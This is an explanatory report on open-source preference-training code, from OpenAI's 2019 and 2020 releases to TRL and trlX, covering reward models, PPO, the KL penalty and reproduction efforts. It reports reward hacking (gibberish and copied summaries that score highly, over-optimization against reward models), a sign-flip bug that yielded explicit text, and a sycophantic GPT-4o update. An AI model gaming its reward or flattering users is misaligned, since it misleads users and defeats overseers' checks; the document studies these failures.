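# Open-source code for preference training, from OpenAI's 2019 release to reinforcement learning for reasoning

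## What does preference-training code do, and which parts matter for safety?

Preference training adjusts a language model to produce responses people prefer. A language model is a program that takes some text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. Developers first train the model on a very large body of text, which gives it fluency and knowledge but not the habit of answering questions. All later training is called post-training, and preference training is one kind. Its classic form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare responses, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the language model is then trained to produce responses that the second model scores highly.

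OpenAI released code for training a language model on preferences in 2019. Other open-source libraries, including trlX, TRL, OpenRLHF and verl, later replaced it. The methods also changed. Direct preference optimization (DPO) removed the separate scoring model. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), now common in training models to reason, removed the learned value function, which predicts the score a response will receive. Most of these changes are easiest to understand as edits to the 2019 training loop.

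### The loop

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) used a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network. One of the model's tasks was to continue a book excerpt in a positive and happy tone. Nobody can write a formula for "happy", so the researchers asked people to judge the continuations.

The code takes an excerpt and samples four continuations from the model. A paid labeler reads all four and picks the best. The team had tried asking for scores out of ten, but people could not keep fine-grained scores consistent, and comparisons were almost as useful. About 5,000 choices were enough for the style tasks, and the team collected up to 60,000 for summarizing articles and Reddit posts.

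Next comes the reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns one number. It starts as a copy of the language model with a new final layer that outputs a score instead of a next-token prediction. The usual way to fit it to comparisons is the Bradley-Terry model, which turns the gap between two scores into a probability that a person prefers one response to the other. If $y_c$ is the chosen response to prompt $x$ and $y_r$ the rejected one, then

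$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

and training minimizes the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big).$$

If the reward model gives both responses the same score, it predicts a 50% chance that the chosen response is preferred, and the loss is 0.69. If it scores the chosen response 2 points higher, the predicted probability is 88% and the loss falls to 0.13. If it scores the chosen response 2 points lower, the loss is 2.13, and training raises the chosen response's score relative to the other. As Lambert (2025) points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, only the difference between the two scores matters, so adding 100 to every score changes nothing. That is why Ziegler and colleagues rescaled their scores to have mean 0 and variance 1 before using them. Their own loss compares four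 responses, and with two it reduces to Bradley-Terry. The paper prints this loss without the leading minus sign, so the printed formula is a quantity to maximize.

The next stage trains the language model itself, now called the policy, meaning a rule for choosing the next token. The policy generates a response to a prompt (a rollout), and the reward model scores it. An algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) then adjusts the policy's parameters to make the tokens of high-scoring responses more likely. Ziegler and colleagues ran two million rollouts, far more than the number of human labels used to train the reward model, which was at most 60,000.

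A raw score is a poor training signal, because 0.4 may be good for a grim excerpt and bad for a cheerful one. PPO therefore also uses a value model, or critic, which estimates at each token how much reward is still to come. The advantage, $A$, is the reward received minus the reward the value model predicted. PPO makes a token more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. The reward model and the value model are easy to confuse because both output numbers about text. The reward model scores a finished answer, and its parameters stay fixed while PPO runs. The value model makes predictions partway through an answer and has to keep learning as the policy changes. In the 2019 code, the value model was an extra output on the policy network. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) notes that a learned baseline of this kind makes the updates less noisy without biasing them,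 and that recent pipelines often skip it and compare a group of responses instead.

The "proximal" in PPO refers to a limit on each update. Let $w$ be the token's probability under the updated policy divided by its probability under the policy that wrote the rollout. PPO maximizes

$$\min\big(wA,\ \mathrm{clip}(w,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A\big)$$

with $\epsilon$ typically 0.2, so once a good token has become 20% more likely, there is nothing further to gain from it in that round. This limit compares the policy with itself a moment earlier. Over thousands of updates it can still travel a very long way.

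### The penalized reward

The last model in the loop exists to stop that. The reference model is a frozen copy of the language model from before reinforcement learning began, and the code charges the policy for moving away from it. Ziegler and colleagues write the policy as $\pi$, the reference model as $\rho$, and the reward that PPO sees as

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)}.$$

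The second term is the KL penalty, named after the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The team also tried training without the penalty, using a classifier of positive product reviews as the reward. One continuation, which presumably scored very well, began "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!"

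*The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023), a close reading of OpenAI's code by Hugging Face, which maintains TRL, includes an example small enough to work through by hand. The prompt is "usually" and the response is the three tokens ", he would". After one update, the policy's log-probabilities differ slightly from the reference model's. The reward model scores the whole response 0.4, which the code adds at the last token, and $\beta$ is 0.15, the starting value for the 2019 style tasks.

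| Token | Reference log-prob. | Policy log-prob. | Difference | Token reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| , | -3.3213 | -3.6528 | -0.3315 | 0.050 |
| he | -4.9980 | -5.0406 | -0.0426 | 0.006 |
| would | -3.8690 | -3.2339 | 0.6351 | 0.305 |

In the last row, the policy now gives "would" a probability of 3.9%, up from 2.1%. The penalty is 0.15 × 0.6351, or 0.095, which leaves 0.305 of the 0.4. The first two tokens became less likely than they were under the reference model, so their penalties are negative and add a small bonus. Averaged over everything the policy might write, the log-ratio is never negative, so drifting from the reference model always incurs a penalty on average. The response's total reward over the three tokens is 0.361.

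The text of the Hugging Face post omits the minus sign and adds $\beta$ times the difference. This would make the token rewards -0.050, -0.006 and 0.495, and would reward the policy for moving away from the reference model. The 2019 paper subtracts the term, as does *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025), which gives the same per-token recipe, so the error is in the post's text.

According to Ziegler and colleagues, the penalty keeps the policy's output varied and close to the kind of text for which the reward model's scores are meaningful. In the style tasks, labelers judged only the style, so the team also relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic. For some runs, the code adjusted $\beta$ by up to 2% per step, raising it when the policy had moved past a target distance and lowering it when the policy was closer.

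*Equilibrate RLHF* (2025) describes the common practice of repeating reward learning and policy training over several rounds, with each round's starting model as the new reference. The reference model is therefore frozen only within a round, so the penalty limits drift in each round but sets no fixed limit on the total drift across rounds.

### Seven parts that bear on safety

Some of the parts that matter for safety are steps in the loop, and others sit in the code and data around it.

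1. Collection of human labels. This is where human judgment gets in, and it is noisy to begin with: on four-way choices, Ziegler and colleagues agreed with one another only about 60% of the time, against 25% for guessing.
2. Learned reward models. The policy will exploit a reward model's mistakes as readily as it follows its good judgments. *Compendium of problems with RLHF* retells the case of an OpenAI model, over-trained on a reward for positive sentiment, that answered every prompt with a wedding party. Lambert gives a later example, the April 2025 update to GPT-4o after which the model warmly agreed with a user who felt like a god and a prophet.
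3. The KL penalty with its reference model. This is the only part of the loop that limits how far the policy drifts over a whole run, and the same calculation gives a running measurement of the drift.
4. Separate harm objectives and safety data. When one score covers everything, a response can win back in helpfulness what it loses in harm. The 2019 setup had a single score, and its instructions for the sentiment task simply told labelers to treat sexually explicit or offensive text as strongly negative.
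5. Sample logging, alarms and ways to stop a run. A bug in OpenAI's code once flipped the signs of the reward and the KL penalty together, so the policy stayed fluent while it sought out the text labelers rated worst. Given the instruction about explicit content, it was soon writing nothing else. The team was asleep and found out after training had finished. Ziegler and colleagues wished afterwards for something like Toyota's Andon cord, with which any worker can stop the production line.
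6. Safety evaluation during training. A reward that the policy is gaming goes up just as a legitimate one does, so someone has to test the model on something other than the reward while there is still time to intervene.
7. Reproducible recipes. Outsiders can check a safety result only if they can rerun the training, and small details matter. Hugging Face found that the same optimizer settings in two machine-learning frameworks, TensorFlow and PyTorch, produced early updates that differed about sixfold in approximate KL divergence. *Open problems and fundamental limitations of RLHF* makes the broader case that openness about training would help outsiders hold companies to account.

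As of late 2026, each of these parts falls into one of four categories. A part still runs if people can execute its original code unchanged. It is rewritten if newer code does the same job. It is optional if a library includes it but leaves it off by default. A rewritten part that is off by default counts as optional, because anyone who copies the example script trains without it. A part is gone if nothing in the current libraries does its job.

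### Is this safety work at all?

Calling any of this code safety infrastructure is contentious, because it also made language models much easier to sell. Ziegler and colleagues described both a capability motive and a safety motive. The capability motive was that purely supervised training could not correct the mistakes a model makes when it generates its own text. The safety motive was that methods such as debate, in which AI systems argue in front of a human judge, need models that can learn from people through language.

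*Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (Christiano, 2023) is the best-known defence. Christiano co-wrote the 2019 paper and later led the team. He argues that the simplest plausible route to alignment is to have people evaluate what a model does and train the model toward what they rate highly. Before 2017, most of the researchers he talked to thought this was impractical because human evaluations cost too much. In his view, someone had to show that the basic version worked before anyone would take its deeper failures seriously or could study them in a real system. He grants that RLHF made models more useful, but thinks the commercial effect was small at the time because imitating good examples worked nearly as well. He also expects that others would have developed RLHF anyway. His "wild guess" is that his own work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 brought powerful AI closer by a few days. He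 warns against treating every advance in RLHF as an advance in alignment.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, disagreed in the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. In his view, RLHF was nearly the only difference between ChatGPT and the older GPT-3, and ChatGPT alone had the effect of about $10 billion in extra AI investment and started a race between Google and Microsoft. He had been telling RLHF researchers for two years that they were removing a commercial bottleneck. Christiano replied that ChatGPT took off because it was a standalone assistant anyone could try, and that supervised training on good dialogues would have worked about as well. Habryka later proposed Microsoft's erratic Bing chatbot, "Sydney", as a test of that claim, because it seemed to have been trained without RLHF and he judged it economically unviable. This is weak evidence because it relies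 on an outsider's guess about how Microsoft trained the system.

Christiano and Habryka's estimates of ChatGPT's effect were closer than their argument suggests. Christiano guessed that not releasing it would have slowed AI timelines by one to four weeks, and Habryka guessed about eight to sixteen weeks.

Later experience favors Habryka on whether supervised training would have been good enough. Lambert credits RLHF with making ChatGPT's success possible. He reports that after several papers offered cheaper substitutes based on imitation, researchers kept finding that models needed RLHF or something close to it. This makes the commercial effect larger than Christiano allowed, but it also makes it more likely that another lab would soon have built the same thing, which was the other half of his defence.

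## What did OpenAI release in 2019 and 2020, and does it still run?

OpenAI published code for both its 2019 and its 2020 paper on training language models on human preferences. The 2019 repository, *lm-human-preferences*, contains code for training a reward model on human choices and then training a policy against it with PPO. It also includes some trained models and human labels, but no code for collecting labels. Ziegler and colleagues released only the offline version of their method, in which people judge samples from the original model before PPO starts, although their best summarization results came from labels collected while the policy was training. OpenAI tested the public code only on the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, but the labels came from runs with the 774-million-parameter model.

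The 2020 repository, summarize-from-feedback, accompanies *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), a paper on summarizing Reddit posts. Its README (OpenAI, *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback*, 2020) gives commands for generating summaries with the finished policy and scoring them with the finished reward model, but no commands for training either model. The repository is valuable for its data, 64,832 human comparisons between pairs of summaries. Each record shows the post, both summaries, which model or person wrote them and which one the labeler chose, often with a confidence rating. Many also include a note on how the labeler understood the summary before reading the post. For one garbled summary of a post about a car crash, the note is "Was the accident caused by driving fast."

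Both teams gave safety as a reason for their work. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), the blog post announcing the first paper, says the aim was to bring safety techniques closer to "machines talking to humans", and that learning rewards from language lets training include criteria like "don't lie". Stiennon and colleagues reasoned that the details a summarizer makes up are easy to spot and do little harm, but that more capable systems will make subtler and more dangerous mistakes. They also warned that the same method could train a model to manipulate people.

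### Good style, copied summaries

The style tasks needed few labels. Labelers preferred continuations from a model trained on 5,000 human choices over those from the original GPT-2 88% of the time when the goal was happy text and 86% when it was vivid description. Ziegler and colleagues found no measurable gain from using 20,000 choices instead. They also trained a model using an existing classifier of positive Amazon reviews as the score, and labelers preferred the model trained on human choices to this one 77% of the time.

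After training on 60,000 human choices, the summarization policy copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news articles. It was selective about what it copied, and usually skipped irrelevant preambles. About 78% of its news summaries began with the article's first three words, but this fell to about 1% when the article opened with such a preamble. The original GPT-2 also skipped preambles, so this behavior may not have come from reinforcement learning.

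Labelers preferred the copied summaries to the human-written reference summaries 96% of the time on Reddit and 84% on news. They liked a no-model baseline, which repeated the first three sentences of the text, even better.

The researchers disagreed with their labelers and found the reference summaries accurate and better at capturing the main point. Copying does help keep summaries truthful. When the researchers checked 30 summaries from each dataset, 26 of the policy's Reddit summaries and 29 of its news summaries were accurate, compared with 8 and 19 for a model trained to imitate the reference summaries. The labeling instructions penalized inaccuracy and did not mention copying. But OpenAI did not think this fully explained the labelers' choices. It suspected that labelers also favored copying because they wanted to work quickly and could quickly check whether a sentence appeared in the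 source.

The agreement rates fit that suspicion. On Reddit summaries, two labelers chose the same one of four options 46% of the time, while a labeler and a researcher did so only 38% of the time. On the sentiment task, labelers agreed with each other less often (38%) than with researchers (44%). The researcher figures come from small samples, so this is only suggestive, but it is what one would expect if labelers shared a habit that the researchers did not. The reward model then learned the habit, and reward curves would not have shown the problem.

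### The KL penalty and its controller

When Ziegler and colleagues trained a policy without a KL penalty, it produced the same "These These These" gibberish after three unrelated book excerpts. Policies trained this way scored about +8.0 on average, which means the review classifier assigned a 99.97% probability that the text was positive. The team then added an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for spreading its probability over many tokens. The output was slightly more varied gibberish, including the phrase "Love this ride instantly tightly", and it scored just as well. Encouraging variety was therefore not enough, and the policy needed the reference model to pull it toward text that people might write.

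Setting the strength of that pull was awkward, because two runs with the same $\beta$ and different random seeds could end up at quite different distances from the reference model. For the style tasks, the team chose the distance instead and let the code adjust $\beta$. After each batch of $n$ rollouts, the adaptive KL controller multiplies $\beta$ by

$$1 + \mathrm{clip}\!\left(\frac{\mathrm{KL}}{\mathrm{target}} - 1,\ -0.2,\ 0.2\right)\cdot\frac{n}{\mathrm{horizon}}.$$

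Hugging Face lists the settings as a starting $\beta$ of 0.15, a target of 6 and a horizon of 10,000. The paper gives the same target for descriptive text but 10 for happy text. The targets are in nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. At 6 nats, a typical continuation is about 400 times as likely under the policy as under the reference model ($e^6 \approx 403$).

If the KL divergence reaches 9 nats, it is 50% above target, and the clip cuts that error to 20%. With the paper's batches of 1,024 rollouts, $\beta$ then rises by 0.2 × 0.1024, or about 2%, from 0.150 to 0.153. If the KL divergence stays that high, $\beta$ doubles in about 34 batches, and a full run has nearly 2,000. The horizon therefore sets how quickly the controller changes $\beta$.

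The controller also lowers the penalty when the two models are too close, which lets the policy drift out toward the target. The team wanted comparable runs, not a safety limit, but the controller still guards against runaway drift better than a fixed penalty does. It keeps raising the penalty while the drift is above the target, whereas a large enough reward can outweigh a fixed penalty. The summarization runs used a fixed $\beta$ of 0.1 for news and 0.03 for Reddit.

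### Collecting labels during training

A reward model trained only on the original model's writing may score the policy's samples inaccurately once the policy writes differently. For summarization, Ziegler and colleagues therefore collected labels online, sending the policy's latest samples to labelers throughout the run. The system kept at least 1,000 questions waiting with labelers, retrained the reward model 19 times, and paused PPO whenever the labels fell behind schedule. Labelers preferred the online model's summaries to the offline model's for about 65% of articles.

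The team still decided against collecting labels online again. A bug in data collection, reward modeling or PPO broke the whole run, and engineers often had to switch an online job to offline mode to debug it. According to OpenAI, the labeling company, Scale AI, had to return answers in about 30 minutes, which left little time to check them. By the time Scale identified a careless worker, the reward model might already have learned from that person's answers. The researchers proposed working in batches instead. They would collect labels, train the reward model, freeze it while training the policy, and then collect more labels on the new policy's outputs.

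Stiennon and colleagues did this in 2020. They also worked much more closely with their labelers, giving them detailed training, regular feedback and a shared chat room for questions. Labelers agreed with researchers on 77% of comparisons, about as often as researchers agreed with one another (73%). Each comparison was between two summaries, so guessing would give 50% agreement, and these figures are not directly comparable with the 2019 numbers.

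People preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human feedback to the reference summaries 61% of the time, against 43% for a model ten times its size trained only to imitate examples. Some of the gain came from longer summaries. With length corrected for, people still preferred the summaries from a larger, 6.7-billion-parameter feedback model to the references about 65% of the time. Training that model with PPO took the equivalent of about 320 days on a single GPU, the kind of processor used to train neural networks.

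Even with better labels, optimizing too far against the reward model made summaries worse. The team trained a series of policies against an earlier reward model, using weaker and weaker KL penalties. Summaries improved at first and then got worse, although the reward model predicted continued improvement. At the weakest penalties, its scores were negatively correlated with human preferences, so higher-scoring summaries tended to be worse.

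### The sign-flip bug

In 2019, a refactor (a reorganization of existing code) introduced a bug that flipped the signs of the reward and the KL penalty, so the code used even good labels backwards. Ziegler and colleagues explain that flipping the reward alone would usually produce incoherent text, but with both signs flipped the policy stayed fluent.

This is confusing at first, because simply negating both terms of the penalized reward gives $-r + \beta\log(\pi/\rho)$, which pays the policy to move away from natural language. The reported behavior makes sense if one flip applied to the total reward and the other to the penalty inside it:

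$$R_{\text{bug}} = -\Big(r + \beta\log\frac{\pi}{\rho}\Big) = -r - \beta\log\frac{\pi}{\rho}.$$

The penalty changes sign twice, so it works normally, while the reward model's score changes sign only once. This is a reconstruction, since the paper does not print the faulty code, but it matches what the policy did.

Ziegler and colleagues show that with the correct reward, the optimal policy gives each response a probability proportional to $\rho\,e^{r/\beta}$. With the bug, the probability is proportional to $\rho\,e^{-r/\beta}$ instead. Suppose the reference model gives two continuations equal probability, one scores +1 and the other −1, and $\beta$ is 0.5. The correct policy favors the good continuation by about 55 to 1, and the buggy policy favors the bad one by the same ratio. Both policies still avoid gibberish, because its probability under the reference model, $\rho$, is tiny.

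In the actual run, the model wrote sexually explicit continuations even when the excerpt was innocent. Labelers had been told to give such text very low ratings to keep it out, but the bug rewarded the model for producing low-rated text.

The researchers were asleep, so nobody stopped the run, and the usual automatic measurements might not have revealed the problem. If the reconstruction is right, the KL divergence would have looked healthy and the total reward, as the code calculated it, would have been rising. A person reading a few samples would have noticed the problem immediately.

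The team proposed a version of Toyota's Andon cord that would let any labeler stop training. Labelers read the policy's latest output throughout an online run, so they are well placed to report a problem, and they need no knowledge of machine learning to do it.

### Running the 2019 code in 2023

OpenAI has marked both repositories as archives and does not expect to update them again. In the README for the 2019 release, OpenAI also warns that the code "may no longer work" after the associated files were moved from Google's cloud to Microsoft's.

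Some of those files are no longer available. In *About bookCorpus and tldr/train-subset.json*, a user named shuyuthriving asked on Hugging Face's website for copies of the missing book passages and a missing Reddit training file. Shengyi Huang, the lead author of Hugging Face's reproductions, has posted surviving files for all four tasks under the username vwxyzjn, in a dataset also called *lm-human-preferences*.

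In 2023 Hugging Face got the original code to run, using similar public datasets in place of the lost or corrupted ones. It worked on only one setup, eight Nvidia V100 processors with 32 GB of memory each. A single V100 runs out of memory because the code is designed to split a large batch across eight processors, and eight V100s with 16 GB each also run out. The code doesn't run on Nvidia's newer A100, which needs software that the old version of TensorFlow does not support. Only Amazon's cloud rented out the right machine. A summarization run took almost four days, or about $3,000 at Amazon's hourly price.

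The team then rewrote the code in newer frameworks, PyTorch and JAX in Hugging Face's version, and produced learning curves nearly identical to OpenAI's on the style tasks. To match them, the team had to find a difference between TensorFlow's and PyTorch's versions of Adam, the optimizer that turns gradients into parameter updates. Adam divides each parameter's update by a running estimate of how large its gradients have been, plus a small constant $\varepsilon$ that prevents division by zero. TensorFlow adds $\varepsilon$ unchanged. In PyTorch, the equivalent term is $\varepsilon\sqrt{1-\beta_2^t}$, where $t$ is the number of updates so far and $\beta_2$ is an Adam setting unrelated to the KL coefficient. With the usual $\beta_2$ of 0.999, this term is about 32 times smaller on the first update, so parameters with small gradients get much larger updates in PyTorch. The difference disappears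 as training goes on.

With the same nominal settings, early updates in PyTorch had an approximate KL divergence of 0.0024, compared with 0.0004 in the original, and PPO's clipping took effect 4.4 times as often. One token became 1.8 times as likely, while the largest increase in the original was 1.2 times. The difference almost disappeared when the team wrote a version of Adam that followed TensorFlow's formula. The smallest GPT-2 performed about the same with either version, but the largest did not, and in one sentiment run its KL divergence from the reference model spiked to 17.5. This matters when the KL coefficient is treated as a safety setting, because an optimizer default can change how far the policy moves before the penalty corrects it.

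Hugging Face did not reproduce the 2019 summarization results. Training was brittle. In the run the team describes, the reward went up, but the policy overfitted instead of becoming a "smart copier" like the one in the original paper.

### Reproducing the 2020 results in 2024

The 2020 paper had no released training code, so in 2024 Hugging Face, with researchers from Mila in Montreal and Fuxi AI Lab, built the whole pipeline from scratch. They used Pythia, a family of openly available language models, at 1 billion, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters, and trained each size with four random seeds. They used a single learning rate throughout, whereas OpenAI had searched for a good one at each stage.

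Larger models did better, as in the original. With GPT-3.5 as judge, the best 6.9-billion-parameter model's summaries beat the human-written ones nearly 80% of the time. Both larger sizes also beat OpenAI's released 1.3-billion-parameter model. An AI judge is a weaker test than human labelers, and this one may favor longer summaries, since win rates rose with length. Still, PPO beat plain imitation at every summary length, so length does not explain the whole gain.

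Two of the four 1-billion runs failed in a familiar way, with KL divergence reaching about 50 and 85 and GPT-3.5 preferring their summaries less than 20% of the time. One policy ran words together, as in "Mybestfriendrecentlyblockedmeinsocialmedia". Yet both runs scored higher than the others on the code's own measure, the reward after the KL penalty. The KL coefficient $\beta$ was fixed at 0.05, so a divergence of 85 reduced the reward by only 4.25 points, and the policy could gain more than that by exploiting the reward model. The smallest reward model was also poor, agreeing with GPT-3.5 only about 40% of the time, against 73% and 77% for the larger two. A 2019-style controller with a modest target would have kept raising $\beta$ in both runs.

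The team documented more than 20 details that affect the result, and for some of them it had to infer what OpenAI had done. The 2020 paper reports a million PPO rollouts but only 116,722 training posts, so the team made an "educated guess" that OpenAI reshuffled and reused the posts. It also suspected that OpenAI gave a fixed score of −1 to any summary that did not finish within the length limit. The fixed score matters because the reward model's score is meaningful only at the token that marks the end of a summary. If the same token is also used for blank padding, the model never learns to stop, because training code normally ignores padding.

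### What passed on as code, and what only in writing

Very little of OpenAI's code is still in use as OpenAI wrote it. The 2019 training loop, including the adaptive controller, survives in rewritten form because Hugging Face could run the original and revise its own version until the numbers matched. In 2023 the original code could barely be run unchanged, and only with substitute data, so it is better to count it as rewritten than as still running.

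The 2020 training method had to be reconstructed from the paper, clues in the inference code and some good guesses. OpenAI's original comparison data was still usable four years after its release, when the 2024 team trained its reward models on it. This suggests that a well-documented dataset stays useful longer than code tied to one version of TensorFlow.

The papers explain how to instruct labelers, monitor their agreement and collect their answers in batches, but OpenAI released no software for any of this. The 2019 paper and blog post only suggested the stop cord, which would let labelers halt a bad training run. It could not have worked in the public code, which collects all its labels before PPO begins, so no labelers are involved by the time a run goes wrong.

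## Why did trlX stall while TRL lasted?

TRL (Transformer Reinforcement Learning) began as Leandro von Werra's PyTorch rewrite of OpenAI's 2019 code. It was small and offered little besides PPO. Hugging Face's *Trainer* documentation for version 0.5.0 still described the PPO code as largely following the structure in Ziegler and colleagues' paper.

Louis Castricato, who later led an open-source research group called CarperAI, remembers TRL in 2021 as "an abandoned library that was very buggy" in Interconnects' *Interviewing Louis Castricato of Synth Labs and Eleuther AI on RLHF*, a 2024 conversation with Lambert. He and Alexander Havrilla forked TRL, or copied its code to change it separately. They wanted only to add support for DeepSpeed, Microsoft's software for training across many processors, and merge their work back, but they ended up rewriting the whole library as trlX. The project's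 history fits this account. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, credits von Werra with about 40 of trlX's 337 commits, or recorded changes.

### A library for large models

CarperAI's README for trlX lists two algorithms, PPO and implicit language Q-learning (ILQL), and two backends for running them. Accelerate, a Hugging Face library, handles models of up to 20 billion parameters. Larger models need Nvidia's NeMo, which can divide a single layer among several GPUs. Castricato says the team typically used about 100 GPUs to run PPO on a 70-billion-parameter model.

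Starting a run takes one line. This is the README's example with a variable name shortened:

```python
trlx.train("gpt2", reward_fn=lambda samples, **kwargs: [s.count("cats") for s in samples])
```

The reward function takes a batch of rollouts and returns a number for each, in this case how often "cats" appears. PPO then trains GPT-2 to write "cats" as often as the KL penalty allows. A reward model trained on human choices can replace the word count, and so can a program that checks answers to math problems. This is convenient, but nothing in the interface distinguishes a careful model of human judgment from a word count.

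Memory was the main obstacle at this scale, because PPO needs a policy, a reference model and a reward model at the same time. trlX reduces memory use with a "Hydra" design, in which the policy and the reference model share their lower layers. Those layers stay frozen during training, so only the upper layers need two copies. *trlX* (Havrilla, Zhuravinskyi and colleagues, 2023) reports that about half the layers could be frozen on a simple sentiment task without losing any reward. For the larger models this saved nearly 50% of the memory.

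Freezing layers also kept the policy closer to the original model, and Havrilla and colleagues say they could sometimes drop the KL penalty entirely. That is risky for anyone who relies on the penalty for safety, because in the team's own dialogue experiments, with only eight layers unfrozen, the policy still overfitted heavily to the reward model when the penalty was too weak.

### Learning without rollouts

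ILQL is an offline method, meaning it learns from a fixed set of scored texts and generates nothing during training. It adds two kinds of output to the language model, called $Q$ and $V$. For each possible next token, $Q$ estimates the reward the finished text will earn. $V$ estimates the value of the text so far, assuming it continues in one of the better ways found in the data.

Training moves $Q$ toward the reward received at that step plus the value $V$ of the text with the new token added. It moves $V$ toward $Q$, but with a lopsided loss:

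$$\mathcal{L}_V = \begin{cases}\tau\,(Q-V)^2 & \text{if } Q > V\\ (1-\tau)\,(Q-V)^2 & \text{if } Q \le V\end{cases}$$

If $\tau$ is 0.7, the loss penalizes an estimate that is too low 2.3 times as heavily as one that is too high by the same amount, so $V$ ends up closer to the values of the better continuations. A good ending then raises the estimates for the tokens that led to it. Ordinary Q-learning takes the highest $Q$ among all possible tokens, including many that never occur in the data and have unreliable estimates. ILQL avoids that step, which is why its name includes "implicit".

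When the model generates text, the estimates adjust its usual probabilities $\pi$:

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(\text{token}) \propto \pi(\text{token})\, e^{\alpha (Q - V)}.$$

If two tokens are equally likely and their $Q$ values are 0.5 and −0.5, the better token's share rises from 50% to 73% when $\alpha$ is 1, and to 98% when $\alpha$ is 4. The formula has the same form as the optimal policy under a KL penalty, $\rho\,e^{r/\beta}$, so it tends to keep gibberish rare too.

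For preference data, Havrilla and colleagues gave each chosen response a reward of +1 and each rejected response −1. This worked better than using reward-model scores, probably because the reward model sometimes ranked a pair incorrectly. Their best reward model for dialogue agreed with the human choice 72% of the time. With ILQL, trlX users could go straight from human choices to a trained policy, with no reward model or rollouts. DPO later became popular for the same reason. Castricato thinks ILQL would have taken DPO's place if it had come out a week after ChatGPT, though he admits that ILQL is more complicated and had stability problems.

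### The 2023 experiments

Havrilla and colleagues tested trlX on OpenAI's Reddit summarization task, using models with 440 million to 20 billion parameters. Human annotators compared each model's summaries with those of a same-sized model trained only by supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a model to imitate examples. At the two largest sizes, annotators preferred the PPO model's summaries more than 70% of the time. ILQL did slightly worse but needed far less computation. ILQL's summaries were also shorter than the fine-tuned model's, so a preference for longer summaries cannot explain why annotators often chose them.

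The team then trained dialogue assistants on the helpfulness data from Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, a collection of human choices between AI responses. Both PPO and ILQL won at least 60% of comparisons with the imitation models at every size. But the team told annotators that if a user wanted something harmful, they should ignore harmfulness when choosing the more helpful response. Annotators rated harmfulness separately. The high win rates are therefore no evidence of safety, and could partly reflect greater willingness to carry out harmful requests.

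The experiments also give evidence about the "alignment tax", the loss of other abilities that can come with preference training. The original 20-billion-parameter model scored 25.9% on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge. Supervised fine-tuning cut this to 4.1%, and adding PPO left it at 3.7%. When the team applied PPO directly to the original model, the score was 22.7%. Most of the loss in this case came from supervised fine-tuning, although only the larger models could learn the task without it.

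PPO itself needed close supervision. Havrilla and colleagues used large batches and stopped runs early to keep the policy from overfitting to the reward model. Castricato calls good early stopping the main difference between a good PPO library and a bad one. His method is to launch 300 runs, stop about 99% of them, often after three or four updates, and keep the few that look promising. This requires a great deal of computing power. It also selects runs by whatever the monitoring measures, so a policy that games the reward could survive if its training looks smooth.

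trlX kept OpenAI's adaptive KL controller, and the paper's appendix lists a target of 6, as in the 2019 style tasks. The main text instead gives a constant KL coefficient of 0.005 for both tasks. The release notes collected by Ecosyste.ms include a fix in version 0.6.0 to update the controller "with correct KL", which implies that it had been using the wrong quantity. A user of an earlier version could have switched on the controller and still had the wrong amount of restraint.

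The team compared trlX's speed with that of DeepSpeed-Chat, Microsoft's library for the same job. trlX was slightly slower, processing 2.0 samples per second per GPU against 2.1 with a 1.3-billion-parameter model, and 0.41 against 0.44 with a 6.7-billion-parameter model. But it offered more ways to divide a large model among GPUs, along with an offline algorithm.

trlX could also save computation with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains small added matrices and leaves the original parameters unchanged. Training a 20-billion-parameter model with ILQL took 156 minutes on 32 GPUs without LoRA. With LoRA, it took 28 minutes on 16 GPUs, about one-eleventh of the GPU time, and reached almost the same reward.

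### CHEESE and autocrit

OpenAI had released no software for collecting labels, and CarperAI tried to fill that gap with CHEESE, the Coadaptive Harness for Effective Evaluation, Steering, & Enhancement. According to its *FAQ*, CHEESE can collect human feedback while a model is training, and its developers hoped to add a second model to help the labelers. OpenAI had tried collecting labels during training in 2019 and found it too troublesome to repeat.

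In CarperAI's modest example, a labeler sees two images and chooses between them. A message queue carries the questions, and according to the README, questions can remain in it after a program ends and turn up in the next run. Anyone training on live labels would need to watch for this, since answers about an old policy could end up in the new policy's data.

The other companion tool, autocrit, trains reward models. Its README, reproduced by Ecosyste.ms, gives a command for training a 13-billion-parameter model on the Helpful and Harmless dataset. Keeping the reward model in a separate repository suited trlX's interface, which needs only a function that returns scores, but it gave CarperAI another codebase to maintain.

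CHEESE was the first to stop receiving updates. Ecosyste.ms records its last update in March 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's release, and autocrit's in December 2023.

### When trlX stopped, and possible reasons

The last of trlX's six releases, version 0.7.0, probably came out in June 2023, the date given in the software record *trlX* (Castricato, Havrilla and colleagues, 2023). Developers kept changing the code after that, and Ecosyste.ms dates the last update to 8 January 2024. In a later one-year period, users opened seven issues and one pull request (a proposed change to the code), and nobody merged any changes. *Repository Issues*, a listing on the website Good First Issue, still showed the January 2024 date in July 2026, though its other figures look out of date.

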